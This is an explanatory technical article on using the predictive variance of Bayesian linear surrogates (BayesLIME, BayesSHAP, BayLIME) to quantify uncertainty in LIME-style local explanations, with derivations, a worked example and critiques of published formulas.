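# Predictive variance of a Bayesian linear surrogate as a measure of uncertainty in local explanations

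## Local explanations and why they are uncertain

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence use the predictive variance of a Bayesian linear surrogate to express how uncertain an explanation is. The explanation concerns a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the label an image classifier gave to one photograph. The model is a black box, meaning a user can send it inputs and see its outputs but cannot inspect how it computes them, either because its owner keeps it private or because it is a neural network with too many parameters to follow. To explain the label, the user runs the model on altered copies of the photograph and fits a small linear model, called the local surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate is easy to interpret, but it has some error because it is estimated from a limited sample.

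Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, proposed fitting the surrogate by Bayesian regression, which yields both an explanation and a measure of its error. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, extend LIME and KernelSHAP.

### How LIME and KernelSHAP explain one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a French bulldog, and a user wants to know which parts of the picture that probability depends on.

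The user first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are regions of similar pixels. LIME's default algorithm groups pixels by colour and position (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What does LIME really see in images?*). Slack and colleagues used 20 regions per image. A perturbation is a copy of the photograph with some regions hidden, usually by painting them grey. Each perturbation corresponds to a vector z of 20 ones and zeros, with a one for each visible region, so the original photograph is the vector of all ones. There are 2²⁰ possible perturbations, just over a million.

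The user then draws some perturbations at random and queries the black box on each, which gives a probability f(z). Greying out the background might leave it at 0.88, while greying out the face might bring it down to 0.3. Each perturbation also gets a proximity weight π(z), which is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME's usual formula is

π(z) = exp(−D² / w²),

where D is the distance between the perturbation and the original and w is the kernel width, a setting that fixes how quickly the weight falls off. With ordinary Euclidean distance, D² is simply the number of grey regions.

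Last comes the fit. The surrogate is a linear function of the 20 switches, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ₂₀z₂₀, and the user picks the coefficients that make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

minimise over φ: Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², summed over the perturbations.

The coefficient φᵢ is the feature importance of region i. A value of 0.4 for the face means that, in the neighbourhood of this photograph, showing the face adds about 0.4 to the probability of "French bulldog". Practical versions usually penalise large coefficients slightly, and Ribeiro and colleagues also kept only the few most important regions so that people could understand the result. The same method works for text, where the switches remove words, and for tables, where the user varies the columns.

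KernelSHAP solves the same regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one particular choice of π(z) makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in the black box's answer when that region appears, taken over all the orders in which the regions could appear one by one. For M regions, of which |z| are visible, the weight is

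π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)],

where C(M, |z|) counts the ways of choosing |z| regions out of M. With 20 regions, a copy with one grey region has a weight of 0.05 and a copy with ten grey regions has about 0.000001. A copy with only one region still visible also has 0.05, so "proximity" is a loose name for the weight here. The formula gives infinite weight to the untouched photograph and to the fully grey one. In practice this becomes two constraints: φ₀ must equal the black box's answer on the grey picture, and φ₀ plus all the other coefficients must equal its answer on the original. LIME's surrogate has no such constraints and can miss the very prediction it is meant to explain.

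### Why two runs disagree

Very few users query the black box on a million perturbations, because those queries take up most of the running time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. So users take a sample of the possible perturbations, and a second run takes a different sample.

*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes using LIME to explain why a later version of the same network labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". On the hardware used, an application that needed its explanation within 20 seconds had time for about 100 perturbations. Three runs with that number and the same settings produced three noticeably different sets of regions for and against the label. The paper also reports repeating explanations 200 times on a dataset of Boston house prices to measure how well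 the feature rankings agreed. Agreement was very low below roughly 200 perturbations and rose as the number grew.

Some of the instability comes from how LIME draws its random copies. LIME for images typically greys out each region with probability one half, so most copies have about half of their regions grey, as *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out. With 20 regions, about 74 per cent of copies have between 8 and 12 grey regions and only about one in 5,000 has two or fewer, so a sample of 100 will almost never include a copy close to the original. If the kernel is also narrow, nearly every copy gets a tiny weight. At w = 1, for example, a copy with ten grey regions has a weight of about 0.00005. The penalty on large coefficients then outweighs the data. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced LIME's instability to this mechanism.

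### Where the uncertainty comes from

Random sampling is the easiest source of uncertainty to see and to reduce, since making more queries shrinks its effect. Three other sources remain even when the sample is large.

One source of uncertainty is misfit, the gap between the black box and the best possible linear surrogate. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 if one or both of a dog's eyes are visible and 0.1 if neither is. The best linear fit to the four possible cases, weighted equally, starts at 0.3 and adds 0.4 for each visible eye. It predicts 0.3 with no eyes visible, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with two, so it is off by 0.2 in every case. More queries would not reduce this error. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too non-linear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful.

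The choice of proximity kernel is harder to call an error, because there may be no correct kernel. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives an example with a single feature in which three kernel widths produce conflicting estimates of its effect at the same point. LIME's Python implementation for tabular data sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar knows of no good way to find a better value. The spread of the sampled points similarly affects the explanation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data in which a decision tree divides the inputs into six areas, each with its own three important features out of eight. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point in each area. LIME mostly picked the features that the tree used to split the whole dataset.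 LIME recovered the three locally important features in the one area where they drew the samples ten times closer to the point.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found little support for choosing the neighbourhood by how well the surrogate fits. Across 250 explanations of a random forest trained on census data, changes in the sampling procedure altered the surrogate's coefficients without comparable changes in how well the surrogate matched the forest on fresh points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally and more strongly that every such method defines importance through its assumptions. On this view, explanations computed with two different kernels can both be right because they answer different questions about the black box.

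Finally, the black box's own prediction may be uncertain. A classifier that saw few bulldogs in training might give this photograph 0.9, while a second one, trained the same way on slightly different pictures, might give 0.6. LIME works only from the score it receives, so even a very precise explanation of the 0.9 does not reflect this uncertainty. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a prediction about which the model is highly uncertain can give users false confidence.

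*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) instead lists the finite number of perturbations, the randomness of the sampling, the surrogate's approximation error and noise in the model's predictions as sources of uncertainty. The Bayesian surrogate's variance accounts for the sample and the surrogate's misfit, but its calculation holds the proximity kernel and the black box fixed. It therefore does not measure how the explanation would change under another kernel width or after retraining the classifier.

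### Bayesian linear regression in words

Bayesian regression returns a probability distribution over the possible values of each coefficient, whereas ordinary regression returns only one best value. The user begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before any query. In BayesLIME the prior for each coefficient is a bell curve centred on zero, so a region may raise the probability or lower it. The user also assumes that the black box's outputs scatter around the linear surrogate in a bell curve, which is wide for distant perturbations and narrow for close ones. Combining the prior with the observed outputs gives the posterior, the distribution of the coefficients given the data.

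Zhao and colleagues show that, with one feature and equal weights, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the ordinary regression estimate, where the prior counts as a certain number of earlier observations. If the prior is worth 20 observations and there are 80 new ones, a prior mean of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.3 combine to give 0.34. BayLIME uses the prior to bring in outside knowledge, such as the results of another explanation method, so that the explanation varies less from run to run.

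BayesLIME brings in no such knowledge. Slack and colleagues point out that its posterior is centred on the coefficients LIME would have returned from the same perturbations and weights. The Bayesian fit adds the spread around those coefficients. When Zhao and colleagues ran BayLIME with an uninformative prior, its explanations were as inconsistent as LIME's. Bayesian fitting therefore measures the instability without removing it.

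Users usually read the spread as a credible interval, a range that contains the feature importance with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, if the surrogate's assumptions are true. Slack and colleagues give the example of one defendant from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending. LIME gave contradictory importances for this defendant at 100 and 2,000 perturbations. The credible intervals overlapped at 100 perturbations, which showed that the ranking of features was still uncertain. At 2,000, they were narrow enough to identify the defendant's sex as the most important feature.

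The posterior also gives a prediction for a perturbation the user has not yet queried. This prediction is uncertain because the coefficients are not known exactly, and because answers would scatter around the surrogate even if the coefficients were known exactly. The predictive variance combines both sources of uncertainty in a single number, and the next section gives its formula.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

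Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply, and aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the process itself. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) applies this distinction to simulators that contain chance events. Such a simulator gives different results on repeated runs with the same inputs, and more data can't remove that variation. A surrogate that doesn't separate this variation from uncertainty due to limited data will be overconfident in its predictions.

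A trained image classifier is normally deterministic, so it gives the same grey-patched photograph the same probability every time, with no random noise. (A probability of 0.9 means the label is uncertain, but the classifier still returns 0.9 on every run.) The perturbations can still introduce noise. KernelSHAP in principle averages the black box's output over many possible values of the missing features, and a program that estimates this average from a few random draws will get slightly different results for the same z. Using a fixed grey fill avoids this noise.

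The scatter term in BayesLIME's regression has the mathematical form of random noise, but for a deterministic black box it represents misfit, the 0.2 in the example of the dog's eyes. Slack and colleagues describe it as the mismatch between the explanation and the black box. They also show that as the number of perturbations grows without limit, the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero, while the scatter term settles at the bias of the linear model. The uncertainty about the coefficients is therefore epistemic in the ordinary sense. Misfit doesn't fit neatly as either epistemic or aleatoric, since more queries will not reduce it but a more flexible surrogate would. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still lists a reliable uncertainty estimate that takes little compute for a deterministic model among the field's open problems.

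### Bayesian surrogates among the variants of LIME

Bayesian regression is one of many proposed repairs to LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton et al., 2025) catalogues 48 techniques and sorts them by whether they address locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability or efficiency. It lists BayLIME under stability and fidelity and notes that BayLIME changes only how the surrogate is fitted. Two closely related methods are G-LIME, which takes its priors from explanations of the whole training set, and BMB-LIME, which uses BayLIME's uncertainty estimates to diversify the samples and replaces the linear surrogate with a nonlinear one. UnRAvEL-LIME uses uncertainty to guide its choice of perturbations.

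BayesLIME is not in the catalogue. Its main output is an interval around each feature importance, which helps users judge how much to rely on an explanation they already have. The five categories do not quite cover this use.

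## Computing the predictive variance

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP use the same regression model with different proximity weights π(z). The posterior has a closed form, so computing the predictive variance at any perturbation takes a few lines of matrix arithmetic and no further queries to the black box.

### The model

Slack and colleagues make four assumptions about the black box's answer y on a perturbation z:

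y = φᵀz + ε

ε ~ Normal(0, σ²/π(z))

φ | σ² ~ Normal(0, σ²I)

σ² ~ scaled inverse-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

Normal(a, b) is a bell curve with mean a and variance b. In the first line, φᵀz is the sum of the importances of the visible regions, and ε is the remaining error. This surrogate has no intercept φ₀, so it always predicts 0 for the fully grey picture. Adding a column of ones to the data would give it an intercept.

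The second line makes a perturbation's error variance inversely proportional to its proximity weight. A perturbation with weight 1 has error variance σ², and one with weight 0.05 has error variance 20σ². Ignoring the prior, the most probable coefficients under this assumption are the ones that minimise LIME's weighted squared error, so the Bayesian model can reproduce LIME's explanation.

The third line is the prior on the importances. The identity matrix I makes them independent and gives them all the same variance, which is again σ², the error variance at weight 1. Slack and colleagues justify this link by saying that someone who expects the explanation to have a small error should also be more confident about the importances. But the link also means that a surrogate that fits well, with importances much larger than its errors, is unlikely under the prior. If σ is 0.05, for example, the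 prior puts 95 per cent of its probability on importances between about −0.1 and 0.1, so an importance of 0.4 for the dog's face would be very unlikely.

The last line is a prior on σ² itself, from a family of distributions commonly used for unknown variances. It has the same effect as n₀ earlier observations with a mean squared error of σ₀². BayesLIME sets both n₀ and σ₀² to 10⁻⁶, which makes this prior practically irrelevant. Slack and colleagues call the setting uninformative. That is true of the prior on σ² but not of the prior on φ, which has a large effect when there are few perturbations.

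### The posterior

Let Z be the matrix with one row for each of the N perturbations, Y the column of the black box's answers, and W the diagonal matrix of proximity weights. The user then computes three quantities:

V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

φ̂ = VZᵀWY

s² = (1/N) · [(Y − Zφ̂)ᵀW(Y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂]

Given σ², the importances follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean φ̂ and covariance matrix σ²V. The posterior of σ² is a scaled inverse-χ² distribution with n₀ + N degrees of freedom and scale (n₀σ₀² + Ns²)/(n₀ + N). BayesLIME sets n₀ and σ₀² to very small values, so the degrees of freedom are approximately N and the scale is approximately s².

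The matrix V shows how precisely the perturbations so far determine the importances. Chugh and colleagues write its inverse as a sum that starts at I and adds π(z)zzᵀ for each perturbation z. The sum does not include the black box's outputs, so a user can compute V for a planned set of perturbations before running the model on any of them.

The identity matrix inside V comes from the prior on φ and has the same effect as the penalty on large coefficients in LIME. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, describe such a penalty as extra rows of fake data. BayesLIME has one fake row per region, which represents a picture with only that region visible and has weight 1 and an answer of 0. These rows ensure that V exists even when the user has made fewer queries than there are regions. Moore and Schneider (1995), in *Memory-based Stochastic Optimization*, valued the Bayesian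 approach for the same reason when they used a related earlier model to tune industrial processes where every experiment was expensive.

The φ̂ᵀφ̂ term in the formula for s² also comes from the fake rows. The surrogate predicts φ̂ᵢ for the fake row of region i, and the fake answer is 0, so the squared error on that row is φ̂ᵢ². The square bracket is the total of the weighted squared errors on the real and fake rows, and s² is that total divided by N, the number of real rows. The prior therefore contributes to the residual scale, but its contribution shrinks as the number of perturbations grows.

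### From the posterior to the predictive variance

Suppose first that σ² is known. The surrogate's value at a new perturbation z is φᵀz. Since φ has mean φ̂ and covariance matrix σ²V, this value has mean φ̂ᵀz and variance σ² · zᵀVz. The black box's output differs from it by the error ε, which has variance σ² in the derivation by Slack and colleagues. The error is independent of the surrogate's value, so the variance of the output is the sum of the two variances, σ²(1 + zᵀVz).

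In practice σ² is unknown, and the user has to average over its posterior. A scaled inverse-χ² distribution with N degrees of freedom and scale s² has the mean s² · N/(N − 2), provided that N is larger than 2. The mean φ̂ᵀz does not depend on σ², so the averaging brings in no further term:

predictive variance at z = s² · (1 + zᵀVz) · N/(N − 2)

The averaging also turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, the subject of the next section.

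The residual scale s² measures how badly the surrogate fits, including the prior's contribution, and is the same for every z. The 1 in the bracket represents the error in the new answer. The leverage term zᵀVz represents uncertainty about the surrogate's value at z, and is large when z combines regions whose joint effect the earlier perturbations have not determined. Atkeson and colleagues split the variance of a prediction into the same two parts, noise at the new point and error in the estimator. The last factor, N/(N − 2), accounts for s² being only an estimate. It doubles the variance at N = 4 but adds only 2 per cent at N = 100.

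For most realistic sample sizes, the leverage term is the smaller part of the predictive variance. If every weight is 1, the average leverage over the perturbations in the fit is at most the number of features divided by N. For a photograph with 20 regions, the average is at most 0.2 with 100 perturbations and at most 0.02 with 1,000. The size of the predictive variance then depends mainly on s², and the leverage term accounts for differences between perturbations.

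### A worked example

Suppose a black box with two on/off features returns 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four possible perturbations, 00, 10, 01 and 11. Each perturbation has weight 1, and the surrogate has no intercept.

Each feature is on in two perturbations, and both are on together in one, so ZᵀWZ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Adding I raises the diagonal entries to 3. The inverse, V, has 0.375 on the diagonal and −0.125 off it. The entries of ZᵀWY are 1.4 and 1.2, the sums of the answers for the perturbations where each feature is on. Multiplying ZᵀWY by V gives the importances φ̂ = (0.375, 0.275).

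The surrogate misses the four answers by 0.1, 0.125, 0.025 and 0.25. The squares of these errors add up to 0.089. The prior term φ̂ᵀφ̂ is 0.375² + 0.275² = 0.216. Together they make 0.305, so s² = 0.305/4 = 0.076. With N = 4 the last factor in the formula is 2, and the predictive variances follow:

| Perturbation | Black box's answer | Surrogate's value | Leverage term | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
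| 00 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.210 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.210 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.229 |

The variance of 0.229 at 11 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.48, which is very large for a probability. Very little of it arises because the black box is hard to approximate. Of the residual scale of 0.305, 0.216 comes from the prior term and not from errors on real perturbations. The prior also makes those errors larger by pulling the importances towards zero. Ordinary least squares, which has no prior, would give importances of 0.533 and 0.333, with squared errors totalling only 0.013. A linear surrogate therefore suits this black box quite well, but the black box's four answers are too few to outweigh the two fake ones that the prior adds.

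The leverage term at 00 is exactly zero because, with both features off and no intercept, the surrogate's value is 0 whatever the importances are. A zero leverage term means only that more data cannot change the surrogate's value at that point, not that this value matches the black box, which returned 0.1 there.

The regression assigns a variance of 0.229 to the answer at 11, even though the user has already seen that answer and would get 0.9 again from a second query, so the predictive variance is easier to interpret at perturbations the user has not tried.

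### Coefficient, error and prediction

Three different numbers can pass for "the uncertainty" of a Bayesian explanation. The variance of a single importance is

Vᵢᵢ · s² · N/(N − 2),

where Vᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of V. It determines the width of the credible interval. In the example it is 0.057 for both features, and the 95 per cent intervals are 0.375 ± 0.47 and 0.275 ± 0.47. Both contain zero, so four perturbations cannot establish even the sign of either importance. Slack and colleagues estimate these intervals by drawing repeatedly from the posterior, although their appendix also gives the exact distribution of each importance, which makes the drawing unnecessary.

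The variance of the error term is s² · N/(N − 2), or 0.153 in the example. Slack and colleagues judge the quality of an explanation by the density of this error at zero, which they write as P(ε = 0), and prefer explanations for which it is high. Despite the notation, this density is not a probability and can exceed 1. In the example it is about 1.36.

The predictive variance at a perturbation z is the variance of the error plus the uncertainty about the surrogate's value at z. It depends on the covariances between the importances as well as on their variances. For the perturbation 11, the leverage term is 0.375 + 0.375 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.5, because the two estimates are negatively correlated. If the true importance of one feature is higher than estimated, that of the other is probably lower. Adding up the widths of the separate credible intervals would overstate the uncertainty about the sum.

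The differences become plain as N grows. Suppose the user keeps drawing at random from the same four perturbations until each has come up 100 times. The importances are then 0.531 and 0.333, close to the least-squares values, and the variances are as follows:

| | N = 4 | N = 400 | As N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first importance | 0.057 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Variance of the error term | 0.153 | 0.0043 | 0.0033 |
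| Predictive variance at 11 | 0.229 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |

As N grows, only the variance of the importance goes to zero. In the predictive variance, the leverage term and the prior's share of s² disappear and N/(N − 2) approaches 1, which leaves the average squared misfit of the best linear surrogate, here 0.0133/4 = 0.0033. This misfit is zero only if the black box is itself linear near the input, so a user who trusts an explanation only once the predictive variance reaches zero will not trust any explanation of a black box that is nonlinear there.

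Papers differ on which quantity they treat as BayesLIME's uncertainty. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022), which compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in explanations, uses the 95 per cent credible interval for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Chugh and colleagues describe BayesLIME as using the predictive variance as its proxy for uncertainty. Both descriptions are accurate, since Slack and colleagues show the intervals to users and use the predictive variance to select perturbations. Anyone comparing "BayesLIME's uncertainty" across papers first needs to establish which of the two each paper measured.

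### Two traps in the published formulas

The first trap is the 1 in the predictive formula. The model gives the error at z the variance σ²/π(z), so a derivation that followed the model throughout would arrive at

s² · (1/π(z) + zᵀVz) · N/(N − 2).

In their appendix, Slack and colleagues instead give the new error the variance σ², which amounts to setting π(z) to 1. They kept this shorter formula in the version they published at NeurIPS 2021. The choice doesn't affect the worked example, because all its weights are 1, but it makes a large difference for BayesSHAP. With 20 regions, 1/π(z) is at least 20 for every partly grey copy, and close to a million for a copy with ten grey regions.

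In a simple case, the predictive variance matches the surrogate's errors only if s² is divided by the weight. Suppose every perturbation has weight 0.05, the surrogate is off by 0.2 on each, and N is large enough for the prior not to matter. The average weighted squared error is 0.05 × 0.2², so s² is 0.002. The published formula gives a predictive variance of about 0.002, or a typical error of 0.045, which is less than a quarter of the true 0.2. Dividing s² by the weight gives a variance of 0.04 and the correct typical error.

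The shorter formula is correct for locally weighted regression, an older method. Atkeson and colleagues fit a new local model for each prediction and centre the weights on the point being predicted, so the weight there is 1 under the usual kernels. They also divide the weighted squared errors by the total weight instead of by N, which gives 0.04 directly in the case above. Moore and Schneider likewise centre each fit on the query and use a sum of squared weights as the count of data. BayesLIME fits one model around the explained input and uses it to predict at perturbations elsewhere, where the two conventions give different results.

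Restoring 1/π(z) makes the formula consistent with the model, but the model can still be wrong. LIME's weights represent how much a user cares about fitting each perturbation. In the Bayesian model, the same weights determine how large the errors are expected to be. When the outputs are probabilities, a surrogate's squared error on a half-grey photograph could hardly be a million times σ² unless σ² is tiny. The missing factor also affects which perturbations focused sampling selects, as a later section explains.

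The second trap is the definition of s². EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), a method from Chugh and colleagues, uses the same Bayesian surrogate. Their paper defines s² as the sum of the weighted squared errors and the prior term, without dividing by N, but puts it into the predictive formula that Slack and colleagues wrote for the sum divided by N. Taken literally, this makes the predictive variance N times too large. In the worked example, s² would be 0.305, and the predictive variance at 11 would be 0.915 instead of 0.229. At the 500 queries that Chugh and colleagues allow in their experiments, the variance would be 500 times too large and the standard deviation about 22 times too large.

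This appears to be a slip of notation, since the same paper divides by n₀ + N in the posterior of σ² and, in its supplement, in the distribution of the importances. The slip does not affect EAGLE's rule for selecting perturbations, which does not contain s², but anyone who implements the predictive variance from the printed formula will get the wrong number.

The Python library tint has a regression class based on BayesLIME. The class computes s² correctly as a mean but adds an intercept, which the prior shrinks along with the importances. On the four-point example it would return importances of 0.292 and 0.192 with an intercept of 0.167. Its prediction function returns a standard deviation rather than a variance, and omits both 1/π(z) and N/(N − 2). At 11 it would give 0.288, compared with 0.48 from the formula above. The library gives credible intervals as half-widths to add to and subtract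 from the estimate, and by default calculates them from only as many posterior draws as there are perturbations.

The class also has an option that switches off the prior on the importances. It removes the identity matrix from V but leaves φ̂ᵀφ̂ in s². On the same four answers, the fit then has importances of 0.5 and 0.3, an intercept of 0.05 and a mean squared error of 0.0025. The program would report an s² of 0.088, about 35 times the mean squared error. The four-point example is small enough to check by hand, so it is a convenient test for any implementation. With all weights at 1, no intercept and the prior in place, s² should be 0.076 and the predictive variance at the point 11 should be 0.229.

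## Choosing a Student-t or a Gaussian predictive distribution

A user who wants a range for the black box's output at a new perturbation needs the shape of the predictive distribution as well as its variance. The shape depends on how the user handles σ², the error variance of the surrogate. BayesLIME averages over the possible values of σ², which gives a Student-t distribution, while BayLIME uses a single value, which gives a Gaussian. The difference is large after four queries but almost disappears after a few hundred.

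### Three treatments of the error variance

If the user knows σ², the predictive distribution at z is Gaussian with mean φ̂ᵀz and variance σ²(1 + zᵀVz). Known error variances are common in measurement, where a manufacturer can state an instrument's precision. But in a local surrogate, σ² mostly represents misfit, whose size a user can learn only by querying the black box.

The user can also estimate σ² from the answers, put the estimate into the same formula and treat it as exact. The predictive distribution is still Gaussian, but it leaves out the uncertainty about σ², which can be large. In the four-point example, where s² is 0.076, the 95 per cent credible interval for σ² runs from 0.027 to 0.63, a 23-fold range. With 100 perturbations the interval is 0.77 to 1.35 times s², and with 500 it is 0.89 to 1.14 times s².

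The remaining option is to average the Gaussians for all possible values of σ², weighting each by its posterior probability. In a simulated classification experiment, Minka (1998, *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*) found that averaging did better than plugging in either the maximum-likelihood estimate or the unbiased one.

### The Student-t as a mixture of Gaussians

The average has a closed form. Write m for the surrogate's value φ̂ᵀz, c for 1 + zᵀVz, and ν for the degrees of freedom, which in BayesLIME equal the number of perturbations N. Leaving out constants, the two densities involved are

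answer y given σ²: (σ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−(y − m)² / (2cσ²))

posterior of σ²: (σ²)^(−ν/2 − 1) · exp(−νs² / (2σ²))

Multiplying them adds the powers of σ² and the terms in the exponents:

(σ²)^(−(ν+1)/2 − 1) · exp(−[νs² + (y − m)²/c] / (2σ²))

As a function of σ², this product has the same form as the posterior, so its integral is standard. Integrating over all positive σ² leaves the square bracket raised to the power −(ν+1)/2. Dividing the bracket by νs², which does not depend on y, gives

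p(y) ∝ [1 + (y − m)² / (νcs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, centre m and scale √(cs²). Banerjee's *Bayesian Linear Model* does the same integration for several predictions at once. The textbook chapter *Linear regression* does it for the coefficients, whose posterior also changes from a Gaussian to a Student-t.

A Gaussian density falls off exponentially with the squared distance from the centre, whereas a Student-t density falls off only as a power of the distance. With four degrees of freedom, an answer more than four scale units from the centre has a probability of 1.6 per cent, against 0.006 per cent under a Gaussian with the same scale. The lecture notes *The Conjugate Prior for the Normal Distribution* describe integrating over the unknown variance σ² as smearing the Gaussian. Banerjee simulates the Student-t distribution by drawing σ² from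 its posterior, then coefficients given that σ², then an answer given both. Most draws of σ² are moderate, but an occasional large one can produce an answer far from the centre.

### BayLIME, the Gaussian case

Zhao and colleagues also fit a Bayesian linear surrogate, but they describe its variances by their reciprocals, called precisions. In the notation used so far, BayLIME's model is

y ~ Normal(φᵀz, 1/α)

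φ ~ Normal(μ₀, I/λ)

Here 1/α plays the part of σ², μ₀ is the explanation the user expects before querying, and λ measures confidence in it. Once the proximity weights W come in, the posterior of φ is Gaussian with

covariance S = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹

mean S(λμ₀ + αZᵀWY)

The predictive distribution at z is then also Gaussian, with variance 1/α + zᵀSz if the new answer has weight 1. When μ₀ = 0 and λ = α, S equals σ²V and the posterior mean equals BayesLIME's φ̂.

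BayLIME offers three options, which differ in what the user supplies:

| Option | Prior mean μ₀ | Prior precision λ | Error precision α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | zero | fitted | fitted |
| Partial | known | known | fitted |
| Full | known | known | known |

The full option assumes a known error variance, which Zhao and colleagues call an ideal scenario. The other two use fitted values. The fitting algorithm updates initial guesses until they stop changing, to find the values that make the observed answers most probable after averaging over the coefficients.

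With a single standardised numerical feature and n perturbations of equal weight w, the weighted average of prior and data mentioned earlier becomes

[λ · μ₀ + αwn · (regression estimate)] / (λ + αwn)

Zhao and colleagues interpret λ as the number of data points behind the prior and αwn as the effective number of new ones. This interpretation needs care because each perturbation adds αw to the total rather than 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, α is 100, and a prior with λ = 20 contributes only a fifth as much as one perturbation at full weight. For an image region visible in half the copies, each perturbation adds half as much on average.

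The prior mean is the same for every run and kernel width, so giving it more weight makes explanations more stable. In the tests of repeated explanations, the prior mean was the average importance of each feature over a set of similar inputs, and λ reflected the number of inputs in the set. Rankings agreed better at λ/α = 200 than at 20. In a test with 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths, informative priors also made explanations less sensitive to the width.

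In other experiments, BayLIME took its prior from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's internal gradients. It then identified influential image regions better than LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM alone at roughly 100 to 400 perturbations. Zhao and colleagues also used BayLIME to explain two networks with backdoors, in which a small image patch triggers a chosen wrong label. With a prior from a backdoor detector, the overlap between the explanation and the true patch rose from 0.385 under LIME to 0.406 for one network, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other. These gains are modest and required knowledge that a user with only query access may not have.

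These experiments evaluate the posterior mean but not its spread. The mean depends on λ and α only through their ratio, and curves with the same ratio were nearly identical in the paper's plots. The spread also depends on α itself. Multiplying both precisions by 100 would make every credible interval ten times narrower without changing any explanation, so good stability scores don't show that the intervals have the right width. Zhao and colleagues leave the use of "posterior confidence" to future work.

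The full option has another weakness as a measure of uncertainty, because its covariance S is calculated without the black box's outputs. Suppose the prior mean for a single importance is 0.5, with the weight of 20 observations, and 80 new observations have a variance of 0.01 around their own average. If the user treats 0.01 as the known σ², the posterior standard deviation is 0.01 whether the new average is 0.3, fairly close to the prior mean, or −0.3, which conflicts with it. Averaging over σ² instead gives a scale of 0.013 in the first case and 0.037 in the second, because the conflict with the prior increases s². Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior may make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", and with a known variance the interval would not widen to reflect this.

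### The size of the difference

A 95 per cent interval under the Student-t is m ± t·√(cs²), where the multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom. Under a Gaussian with s² plugged in, the multiplier is always 1.96.

| Degrees of freedom ν | Student-t multiplier | Excess over 1.96 | Variance factor ν/(ν−2) | 1.96 · √(ν/(ν−2)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.78 | 42% | 2 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 14% | 1.25 | 2.19 |
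| 100 | 1.98 | 1.2% | 1.02 | 1.98 |
| 500 | 1.965 | 0.2% | 1.004 | 1.964 |

The last column gives the multiplier for a Gaussian with the same variance as the Student-t. At the 95 per cent level the two multipliers nearly coincide, so a user who has the full predictive variance, including the factor N/(N − 2), can multiply its square root by 1.96 and be almost right. Multiplying the square root by 2.78 would count the same correction twice. The match is worse at higher levels. At 99 per cent and ν = 4, the Student-t multiplier is 4.60 and the matched Gaussian's is 3.64.

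In the four-point example, the surrogate's value at the perturbation 11 is 0.65 and the scale is 0.338. The Student-t interval is 0.65 ± 0.94, and the Gaussian interval with s² plugged in is 0.65 ± 0.66. If the model's assumptions held, the Gaussian interval would contain the answer only 88 per cent of the time. Neither distribution is bounded, so both intervals extend below 0 and above 1, outside the range of possible probabilities.

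The choice also affects what the user can conclude about the features. The Student-t interval for the first importance includes zero, but the plugged-in Gaussian interval, 0.375 ± 0.33, does not, so a user who relied on it would report a positive effect based on four answers.

With only four answers, the prior on the importances matters at least as much as the treatment of σ². The next table adds two alternatives for the perturbation 11, where the black box returned 0.9. One is a flat prior, under which all importances are equally plausible. The other fits λ and α to the four answers, as BayLIME's non-informative option does, with no intercept.

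| Prior on the importances | Treatment of σ² | 95% interval at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME's | averaged, ν = 4 | 0.65 ± 0.94 |
| BayesLIME's | s² plugged in | 0.65 ± 0.66 |
| Flat | averaged, ν = 2 | 0.87 ± 0.45 |
| Fitted | fitted and plugged in | 0.86 ± 0.21 |

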